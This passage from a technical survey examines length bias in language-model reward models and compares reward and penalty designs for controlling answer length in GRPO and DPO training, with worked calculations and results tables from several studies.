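The comparison within bands can't settle the question either. Suppose training teaches the clothing shop's model to state all three conditions for returns instead of one. Its answers become longer and better, but a comparison at equal length could show no gain because it would compare complete answers with each other. The bands also mix different prompts. A 180-token answer from before PPO probably responds to a question that needed a long answer, while after PPO even simple questions get long answers.

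The comparison shows that the WebGPT model gained little reward by writing better answers of the same length. Finding out whether the extra length was useful requires a different test, such as the one that rescaling provided by accident.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to isolate the effect of length by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to change only their length. GPT-4o tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of length with the effects of those changes. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite to reverse the change in length, then compared the two rewrites, both of which have corrected typos.

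Length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models when measured this way than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a claim about training, because answers did get longer in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. A rewrite that changes only length adds no information, so a small effect means that padding earns little reward. A model can still earn more by adding content that the prompt didn't need.

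Padding also has some effect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and found that four reward models scored the more verbose version higher about 60% of the time. They also tested list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each of the five features. On average, a reward model tended to favour responses with more of a feature, while people slightly disliked them (the correlations with being preferred were +0.36 and −0.12).

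The evidence suggests that length is only partly a sign of quality. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters have some reason to favour them, but reward models also give somewhat higher scores for length that adds nothing.

### Length bias in current reward models

Newer reward models are much less biased towards length than those of 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including one that led a major benchmark for reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also measured five. The table compares the correlations between length and reward in the newer and earlier models.

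| Measurement | Answers compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singhal and colleagues, three datasets | Same prompt | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Fein and colleagues, general prompts | Same prompt | 0.10 |
| Fein and colleagues, maths problems | Same prompt | 0.08 |
| Lamparth and colleagues, general prompts | Different prompts | 0.32 |

The 2026 figures are averages that ignore whether each correlation is positive or negative. The models and prompts also differ from those of 2023, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

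The correlation between length and reward depends as much on which answers are compared as on the date. Across prompts, the two can be correlated simply because some requests call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlations of about 0.1 are more relevant to training than the 0.32 across prompts. But even a weak correlation can have a large effect when β is small.

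In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained, reward rose steeply with length for short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. Lengthening answers therefore increases reward most for a model that starts with short ones.

Language models used as judges can also have a length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they differed most from people on length and vagueness. A developer who uses such a judge to check for excessive length may miss it.

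Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems to create a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer. The verbose answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but chose correctly far more often when the correct answer was verbose.

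Several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. They sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. Training with such a reward model could make answers shorter but less accurate.

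## Rewards for hitting a requested length

A model asked for a 100-word summary often misses that length. Developers can train it by counting the words in each answer and rewarding answers close to the requested length. A program can measure length exactly, unlike formality, so the main choices are how the reward should fall as the error grows and what else to reward alongside length.

### How far models miss

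Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including questions, summaries and stories. Each task came with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction: exactly, at most and at least. That makes 10,800 requests. For exact targets, an answer's score out of 100 depends on its miss as a fraction of the target:

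- if the answer is too short, score = 100 × exp(−5 × miss)
- if the answer is too long, score = 100 × exp(−2 × miss)

An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, while one that is 10% too long scores 82, because a user can delete extra text.

GPT-4o missed exact length targets by 31% on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30%, and o3-mini, the best model, by 13%. Most models did reasonably well on short targets, but none consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models stopped early or refused in more than 10% of cases on average. Scores for "at most" limits were much higher, since any short answer satisfies them.

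Newer models still often miss a requested length. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models met the exact word count about 49% of the time, although their answers were off by less than one word on average. When the instruction changed from "Answer using exactly N words" to "Your answer should have no length other than N words", the rate fell to 37%. Five human annotators all agreed that both instructions ask for exactly N words.

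For longer texts, some researchers enforce a length limit as well as stating it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) set a 3,000-word limit in its prompt for a military planning brief and enforced it before grading. Although 285 briefs stayed under the limit, this doesn't show how well models can hit an exact length.

Targets in tokens seem to be harder to hit. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIFEBench to request between 32 and 1,024 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 missed exact targets by 66% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 91% and GPT-5.4 with thinking by 131%. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so some of GPT-5.4's answers must have been far too long.

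### Why counting is hard for a language model

A model writes one token at a time and stops when it picks a special end token. Nothing in this procedure counts words, and a long word may take several tokens, so the model has to infer from the text so far how many words it has written. It also has to plan ahead, since it may need to begin its last sentence around word 85 to finish neatly at word 100.

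A model's own word count is a poor check on the length of its answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a word count. Models typically wrote too much for short targets and reported too few words, but wrote too little for long targets and reported too many. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number, whatever the true length.

Reasoning helps somewhat, since a model can draft an answer, count its words and revise it before replying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in its thinking, but this only partly corrected the length of short answers, and the model still missed the requested length on long ones.

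### The shape of the reward

A target-length reward is highest when an answer has the requested length. The simplest version is all-or-nothing: 1 if the answer is within a tolerance and 0 otherwise. A linear reward falls steadily with the miss:

reward = max(0, 1 − |target − length| / target)

The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used is the same formula without the floor at zero. An exponential reward falls more and more slowly and never quite reaches zero:

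reward = exp(−|target − length| / target)

For a target of 100 words, a 90-word answer gets a reward of exp(−0.1), or 0.90, and a 150-word answer gets exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The reward in the last row of the table is constant within a range of lengths, as in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trains models to write very long texts. In the table, that range is 90 to 110 words, and the reward falls to zero at 300 words.

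| Reward | 90 words | 150 words | 250 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-nothing, within 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Flat range | 1 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

The zeros matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose the model writes four answers of 130, 150, 180 and 240 words. The all-or-nothing reward gives each answer 0, which is also the group average, so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing about length from this group, even though one answer was much closer to the requested length than the others.

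Under the exponential reward, the same four answers score 0.74, 0.61, 0.45 and 0.25. The average is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the advantages are about 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and −1.4. Training makes the 130-word answer more likely and the 240-word answer less likely, although neither is acceptable yet.

The linear reward has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing one, but only when every answer is at least twice the target length. Developers can avoid this by removing the floor. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, multiplying a length reward by a constant has no effect if length is the only thing rewarded.

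### A direct comparison

Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in Learning Prompt-based Length Control*, trained two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, to summarise news articles. The English prompts asked for "exactly", "about", "within", "more than" or "between" certain numbers of words, with targets from 50 to 150. They compared four rewards:

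- All-or-nothing gave 1 if the summary met the instruction and 0 otherwise.
- Linear deducted one point for each word by which the summary missed, with no floor.
- Linear with closeness also deducted points if a summary met a "within" or "more than" limit but was far from it.
- Exponential with closeness followed the same idea, with a reward of exp(−0.01 × miss) for summaries that broke the instruction.

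The table shows Llama's results on 200 English prompts of each kind.

| Reward | Average miss, "exactly" | Exact hits, "exactly" | Limit kept, "within" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37.2 words | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| All-or-nothing | 25.5 words | 1.0% | 95.5% |
| Linear | 6.1 words | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Linear with closeness | 6.7 words | 5.0% | 56.5% |
| Exponential with closeness | 5.6 words | 4.5% | 61.5% |

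The all-or-nothing reward had a weak result, as the group calculation predicts. Llama initially hit an exact target once in 200 attempts, and each GRPO group had four answers, so about 98% of groups for exact-target prompts would have contained no hit. The improvement from 37.2 to 25.5 words probably came from practice on the easier kinds of instruction.

The differences among the other three rewards on "exactly" prompts are too small to interpret. The two linear rewards are identical for these prompts, yet their results differ by 0.6 words, which is more than the exponential reward's lead over plain linear. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained each model only once per reward, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. The exponential reward is also nearly linear for small misses.

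The last column shows a larger effect. Before training, Llama nearly always stayed within the limit, often by writing much less than it allowed. Training with the closeness rewards discouraged such short summaries, but the model then exceeded the limit about 40% of the time. For a limit of 100 words, the exponential version gives a 102-word summary a reward of 0.98 and a 50-word summary 0.82, so slightly exceeding the limit earns more than staying well below it. When the model trained with the exponential version exceeded a limit, it did so by about five words on average. This may be acceptable for a news summary, but not for a form with a strict word limit.

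No reward shape was best in every test. On varied English prompts, Gemma's average miss fell from 14.6 words to 6.2 with the linear reward and 5.1 with the exponential reward. On Japanese articles, with targets in characters, the exponential reward was again better for Gemma, but the plain linear reward gave Llama a smaller average miss (6.0 characters against 8.2). The all-or-nothing reward made Llama's Japanese results slightly worse than before training.

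Training hardly changed the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama scored 45.6% before training and between 44.6% and 45.6% afterwards, and Gemma stayed within 0.2 points of its original 39.8%. But MMLU doesn't test whether summaries are true, and with the exponential reward, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating of Llama's English summaries fell from 17.8 to 17.2 out of 20.

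One trained model was asked to summarize, in at most 60 words, an article about a woman who died while rafting in Turkey. Its 56-word summary gave her an age that wasn't in the article and said that her family was appealing against the verdict, when it was the four convicted men who could appeal. The length reward was still high because it depends only on the number of words.

### Training the model to count as well

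Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, worked with larger models and a wider range of targets, from 10 to 4,000 words. They used GRPO with the linear reward and added practice at counting words. After the model wrote an answer, the training program showed it the same text with the question "Count how many words are in the text above?" and trained it to give the true number. The weight on counting was highest early in training and gradually fell to zero.

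The table shows the effect on two models. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as format requirements.

| Model and measure | Before training | Length reward only | Reward and counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, miss on LIFEBench | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 80.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
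| Llama-3.1-8B, miss on LIFEBench | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.5 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 85.9 | 73.4 | 81.4 |

Counting practice further reduced the gap between requested and actual length in both models. Training only on counting barely changed their LIFEBench scores, which went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. Counting the length of a finished text is evidently a different skill from stopping at the right place, but practicing it seems to make the length reward easier to learn from.

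The side effects depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost nothing, while Llama-3.1-8B lost about eight points on maths with or without counting practice. Zhang, Du and colleagues describe the loss on general benchmarks as negligible, at most 2.02 points, but this contradicts their own figures for Llama. Developers should test a length-trained model on the tasks they care about, including those where they never ask for a specific length.

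Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers paired with length instructions, was much less effective. It increased Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the requested length on LIFEBench from 31% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the model needs to be trained on wrong lengths as well as right ones, and that long examples may have dominated the training.

### Length alongside other goals

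Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise several documents at once. Their main reward measured how well a summary's topics matched those of the documents, and they used the exponential reward alongside it to control length. In early trials, summaries were up to five times the target length. Measuring length in tokens worked much better than counting sentences, possibly because a model can meet a sentence target with very long sentences.

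Their target was a typical length estimated from a small set of examples, not one the user requested. This trains a model to write summaries of one length, which is enough for a product that always needs the same length. Training a model to follow length requests requires prompts with many different targets, as in the two previous experiments.

Combined rewards also need weights. Li and colleagues divided each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data, and then doubled the weight of the topic reward. *LongWriter-Zero* calculates separate advantages for length, writing quality and format, then averages them. Both methods prevent a reward from dominating just because its values vary more. However, because separate advantages rescale each set of scores, a trivial difference in length can count as much as a serious difference in quality. Giving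 the same length reward to all answers within a range of lengths removes this problem for those answers.

### Length limits in preference pairs

Preference training can teach a model to follow length limits without a numerical length reward. Suppose people preferred a 250-word answer to a 120-word one. A developer can add "Use at most 150 words" to the prompt and reverse the preference, because the longer answer now breaks the limit. If the added instruction is "Use at most 300 words", the preference stays the same because both answers meet the limit. The developer can then train the model on both versions with DPO.

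The same two answers now appear with opposite labels, so the model has to use the number in the prompt and can't succeed by always writing long answers or always short ones. This also counteracts the length bias in ordinary preference data.

Training on preference pairs suits upper limits better than exact targets. A pair shows only which of two answers is better, so a preference for a 120-word answer over a 250-word one doesn't show whether 140 words would have been better than 120. For exact targets, developers would need pairs in which the preferred answer is closer to the target, including pairs where the two answers are almost equally close, with examples both above and below the target.

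### Budgets for reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a user may want to limit that working to save time and money. Zhang, Du and colleagues cite an earlier example of this kind of training, Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to control how long a reasoning model thinks. Here the reward has to cover correctness as well as length. One simple form is

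reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus c × |requested tokens − tokens used|

Suppose the user requests 1,000 tokens and c is 0.0005. A correct answer that takes 1,400 tokens gets 0.8, while a wrong answer that takes exactly 1,000 gets 0. If c is 0.005, the correct answer gets −1 and the wrong one still gets 0, so the model learns to match the requested length even when it hasn't solved the problem. Multiplying the length penalty by ten would make no difference if length were the only reward, but here it changes which answer scores higher.

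Cutting the model off at the budget is a poor way to control length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared it with steering on GSM8K. They trained a second network to estimate how much text remained after each token, then raised the probability of tokens predicted to lead to shorter continuations. At an average of about 200 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 63% of the problems with steering and 6% with a cut-off. The cut-off is an easy baseline to beat because unfinished answers count as wrong, but steering also did better than stating a budget in the prompt.

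Since steering left the original model unchanged, the model must already have been capable of shorter solutions. This is encouraging for reward training, which can make such solutions more likely. Steering also slows generation, and even an optimised version took 1.9 times as long as normal decoding. In this test, it shortened answers on average but didn't guarantee that any one answer stayed within a requested budget.

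### What an exact length can hide

A length reward gives the same score to a good answer and a bad one with the same number of words. If the target is 100 words, an answer with 60 useful words and 40 words of padding gets the full reward. So does an answer that stops mid-sentence at word 100, while a complete answer of 108 words gets 0.92 from the exponential reward. The score can also depend on how words are counted. Zhan and colleagues separate words at spaces, so "thirty-day" is one word and "thirty days" is two.

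Some of these failures are easy to catch. Zhang, Du and colleagues discarded extremely repetitive answers during training, and a program can check whether the last sentence is complete. Padding and missing facts are harder to detect and require a content score or human readers. Comparing quality at similar lengths also helps. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' planning test, a brief's length correlated with its score at 0.70 without the word limit and 0.26 with it.

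Rewarding any length within a tolerance of the target makes padding and cut-off endings less likely, because the model can finish its last sentence without losing reward. If a reader would accept anything from 90 to 110 words, rewarding only exactly 100 encourages the model to add or remove words to correct a difference the reader wouldn't have noticed.

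## Penalties for long answers

A length penalty lowers the reward as an answer gets longer, so it discourages long answers even when the user hasn't requested a length. Since there is no target length, developers have to decide how much quality they would give up for a shorter answer. Singhal and colleagues' length penalty gave a usable result on only one of their three datasets. Later designs differ mainly in which answers they penalise and how they set the strength of the penalty.

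### A fixed deduction per token

The simplest penalty deducts the same amount for every token:

penalised reward = reward − λ × length

With λ at 0.0002, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's total score by 0.02, so they help only if they raise the quality score by more than that. Under the KL formula, the penalty multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−λ/β) for every token. With β at 0.04, 100 extra tokens would cut an answer's odds by about 39% if its quality stayed the same.

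The deduction can distort training when all the answers in a group are equally good or bad. Suppose a model attempts a hard maths problem four times, in 600, 400, 300 and 200 tokens, and gets it wrong every time. Without a penalty, the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the 200-token answer gets an advantage of 1.2 and the 600-token answer gets −1.5, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. The size of λ does not affect these advantages, as with any GRPO reward based on length alone.

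In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed deduction reduced the task reward at every strength they tried. Answers quickly became shorter, and their quality fell.

A fixed limit has a different drawback, which is that it treats easy and hard problems alike. Li and colleagues also trained a model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of fairly hard maths problems, it scored 86.5, close to the 87.2 scored by a model trained without a limit, and used a quarter of the tokens. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, it scored 32.5, against 41.0 for the model without a limit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a softer penalty that starts at a threshold and grows gradually until the limit, but the threshold is still the same for every problem.

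### Penalising only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise length only when the answer is correct:

reward = 1 − α × S((length − mean) / standard deviation) if correct, otherwise 0

S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same prompt, so a long solution to a hard problem isn't penalized more than a short solution to an easy one.

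Suppose three correct answers are 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, and α is 0.2. Their rewards are about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so a correct answer always scores higher as long as α is below 1.

Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for only 100 steps. With a penalty weight of α = 0.1, its average output on maths problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. Training without the penalty (α = 0) also shortened the output, so the penalty caused only part of this reduction. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on GSM8K's school problems, which needed the least reasoning, and by 22% on AIME 2024. The strongest penalty they tried, α = 0.4, shortened answers faster and reduced accuracy more.

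They also had to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer's advantage is then

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73

α cancels, so even a tiny penalty produces a large update. When Arora and Zanette kept the division, both length and accuracy fell sharply.

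Li and colleagues got much worse results from the same penalty over 800 steps. Their AIME 2024 score hardly changed, but their MATH-500 score was 87.2 without a penalty, 76.0 with α at 0.01 and 60.5 with α at 0.2. The two α settings produced answers of similar length (1,349 and 1,265 tokens), although one α was twenty times the other. The calculation above predicts this if Li and colleagues kept the division, which is part of the version of GRPO in their paper.

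The longer training may also have contributed. When a model solves an easy problem every time, its answers' rewards differ only because of length. The penalty compares each answer's length with the current average, so it keeps favouring shorter answers however short they have already become.

Another drawback of giving every wrong answer 0 is that a long, rambling one is penalized no more than a brief one. *ERR+* (2026) raises the reward for correct answers that are shorter than the group's average and lowers it for those that are longer. For wrong answers, it applies only the reduction.

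### Adjusting the penalty to meet a budget

Developers often know what average length they can afford, but not which λ will produce it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, have them choose a token budget and let the training program find λ. An answer within the budget costs nothing:

cost = max(0, (length − budget) / budget)

penalised reward = reward − λ × cost

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token answer has a cost of 0.5. After each batch, the program changes the penalty:

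new λ = old λ + η × (average length / budget − 1)

Here η is a small step size, such as 0.002. λ rises by 0.0005 if the batch averages 2,500 tokens and falls by the same amount if it averages 1,500. Once answers stay within the budget, λ can fall to 0, and training continues as ordinary GRPO. Because the budget applies to the average, the model can still use more tokens on hard problems if it uses fewer on easy ones.

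The program also keeps λ at or below budget / (maximum length − budget). With a budget of 1,500 and a maximum of 4,000, that limit is 0.6. The longest possible answer exceeds the budget by 2,500, which is 1.67 times the budget, so it loses at most 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. A correct answer therefore never scores below a short wrong one. This argument requires a reward of either 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly apply to a graded style or quality score.

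The table shows the results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

LACONIC with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 52% fewer tokens than the original model and was almost as accurate. But GRPO without a length penalty also shortened the output by a third, probably because answers couldn't exceed about 4,000 tokens during training. LACONIC used 29% fewer tokens than that GRPO run.

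Answers to the test problems could run well over budget. A budget of 1,000 tokens led to an average of 1,643, and with a budget of 2,000, answers to AIME problems averaged 3,976. The program adjusts λ using only the lengths measured during training, so developers who need a certain average in use have to measure it on their own prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that gave answers below the budget more reward the shorter they were. Early in training, the model collapsed into extremely short, useless outputs. Setting the length penalty to zero for answers within the budget prevented this.

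They prove that, in an idealised setting, the method's average reward falls short of the best any model could achieve within the budget by at most the budget divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, this bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points, so the measured results are much more informative.

Liu and colleagues trained their models only on maths. On three general tests, LACONIC used 44% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 31.7%, compared with GRPO's 32.3%. This is weak evidence that the training preserves other abilities, because the scores were too low to show much loss. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%, the two methods scored 27% and 29%.

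### A length term in preference optimisation

DPO trains directly on preference pairs and has no separate reward from which to deduct anything. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to put a fixed deduction per token into its loss instead. With the deduction, the KL formula becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((reward − α × length) / β)

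Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + α × length + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model and leaves this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected) + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

An answer's log-ratio is log(new probability / old probability), and the sigmoid σ here gives the predicted chance of the observed preference.

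The last term changes how much the model learns from each pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training both log-ratios are 0, so the length difference alone gives the preference a predicted probability of 73%. The pair's weight in the update is then 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

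Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. In the conversations, the preferred replies averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice that long. The length term brought the average length much closer to that of the model before DPO.

GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, adding the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. Park and colleagues also compared models with similar answer lengths but different values of β, and the length term improved the win rate by up to about 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. Ordinary DPO needed a high β to keep its answers short, which also limited what else it could learn. The length term kept answers short at a lower β, so the model could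 change more in other ways.

In their experiments, DPO's implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variation, even with the length term. Developers who test for length bias using only the original preference data could therefore miss it entirely.

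### When a penalty reverses the training signal

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers works for maths because answers are clearly right or wrong. A reward model or judge gives graded scores instead, and the answers in a group are often close in quality, so a small deduction for length can change which ones training encourages.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same prompt, and the developers deduct 0.0002 per token. The advantages in the table are differences from the group average, not divided by the standard deviation.

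| Length | Quality | Advantage from quality | Penalised reward | Advantage after penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.80 | +0.030 | 0.68 | −0.015 |
| 400 | 0.78 | +0.010 | 0.70 | +0.005 |
| 300 | 0.76 | −0.010 | 0.70 | +0.005 |
| 200 | 0.74 | −0.030 | 0.70 | +0.005 |

The length penalty pushes the best answer's score below the average and the worst answer's above it, so training makes the best answer less likely and all the others more likely. Half the deduction would have left the sign of every advantage unchanged, but a λ that is safe for this group could still be too strong for a group whose answers differ less in quality.

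Li and colleagues tried to prevent short, bad answers from scoring well by multiplying instead of subtracting. Their method, GR³, computes

penalised reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

An answer with a quality of 0 scores 0 at any length, and shortening an answer raises its score more when its quality is higher. α is chosen so that a hypothetical answer with the group's highest quality and average length would almost always have a non-negative advantage.

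This doesn't protect the real answers in the example. With α at 0.3, their rewards become 0.54, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.64, so the ranking is the reverse of the order of quality and all four advantages change sign. The imaginary answer would score 0.80 / 1.3, or 0.62, which is above the average of 0.60, so the group still passes the check.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how often GR³ changes the sign of an advantage. On stored groups of answers with graded scores from three sources, 5%, 12% and 19% of the advantages changed sign. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, the average was 0.3%.

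Their own method, QGLAS (September 2026), lets quality decide the sign of the advantage and length affect only its size:

1. The training program calculates the advantages from quality alone.
2. It finds the average length of the answers with positive advantages.
3. Among those answers, it gives a bonus to the ones shorter than that average. The bonus grows with the relative saving and reaches its maximum when an answer is 50% shorter.
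4. It leaves all other advantages unchanged.

In the example, the 600-token and 400-token answers have positive advantages, and their average length is 500. The 400-token answer is 20% shorter than that, so it gets 40% of the maximum bonus. The maximum depends on the quality scores:

maximum bonus = spread × (0.6 − 0.3 × gap / spread)

The spread, which is the difference between the group's best score and its 25th percentile, is 0.80 − 0.755 = 0.045. The gap between the best and worst scores among the answers with positive advantages is 0.02. The maximum is therefore 0.021, and the 400-token answer receives 0.0084, which raises its advantage from 0.010 to about 0.018. The 600-token answer stays at 0.030, and the two weaker answers stay negative. If the good answers had been closer in quality, brevity would have counted for more.

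Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, an NVIDIA method that adds length adjustments to the reward. They chose settings that made the output about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. "Gain kept" is the share of quality-only training's improvement over the original model that remained.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens | Gain kept |
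| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.46 | 3,792 | 0% | 42.95 | 6,571 | 0% |
| Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 100% | 60.30 | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 55.14 | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 74.9% | 54.80 | 4,935 | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 102.0% | 60.03 | 4,904 | 98.4% |

QGLAS kept 98.4–102.0% of the gain from quality-only training, while the other two methods kept 68.3–75.5%. The excess over 100% is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it doesn't show that shorter answers were better. QGLAS's lead over the other two methods is larger than this variation and appeared with all three random seeds on Qwen3-4B.

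The scores are averages of three benchmarks, which obscures a drop in instruction following. GLM-4.7-Flash's score for following instructions fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with quality-only training and to 39.0 with QGLAS, while its creative writing score rose from 47.5 to 81.8. Most of the loss came from the quality reward, but a method that preserves a reward's effects also preserves the harmful ones. Stronger compression also reduced the gain, with QGLAS keeping 74% of it when it shortened Qwen3-4B's output by 46%.

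Sign reversals explain only part of GR³'s disadvantage. Weng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ but set every reversed advantage to zero, and the share of the gain it kept rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. They also tested QGLAS with a bonus of constant strength, which can't reverse signs, and this version kept only 82.0%. Adapting the bonus to differences in quality therefore seems to matter about as much as preserving the sign.

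### Shorter answers and shorter reasoning

Most of these experiments counted every token the model wrote, including the reasoning before the answer. If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then answers in 300, halving the answer saves 150 tokens, and so does cutting the reasoning by 5%. A penalty on total length can therefore leave the answer as wordy as before. Even the 30% saving from QGLAS doesn't show how much shorter the visible answers became.

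Park and colleagues' results concern visible answers, as do Li and colleagues' chat experiments, which used Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. GRPO raised the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, from 77.2 to 90.6, but the average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With GR³, the score reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length from GRPO brought no benefit on this test.

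That result seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' finding that GR³ loses a quarter or more of the gain. Both teams used the same reward model and a similar α, but Weng and colleagues included reasoning and used different benchmarks. Each team also found that its own method worked best. An independent comparison on visible answers would help settle whether GR³'s sign reversals do much harm there.

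Developers can penalise the length of the reasoning and the length of the final answer separately, as GRLC does. For each part, GRLC gives every answer a length score from 0 for the longest in the group to 1 for the shortest, subtracts the group's average score, and adds a multiple of the result to the reward. It also gives a bonus to the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer, but only if the answer's quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group. A developer who wants careful reasoning but brief replies could set the reasoning weights to zero. Weng and colleagues always used equal weights for the two parts, so their results don't show how well this would work.

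A penalty can also shorten responses to tasks that weren't part of the training. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models to answer maths problems more briefly, and their responses to science questions and coding tasks also became shorter, with little loss of accuracy. This helps developers who want brevity everywhere, but a penalty meant for one kind of request could also shorten answers to others that need more detail.

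### How long reasoning should be

Longer reasoning isn't always more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with several length penalties at different strengths. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

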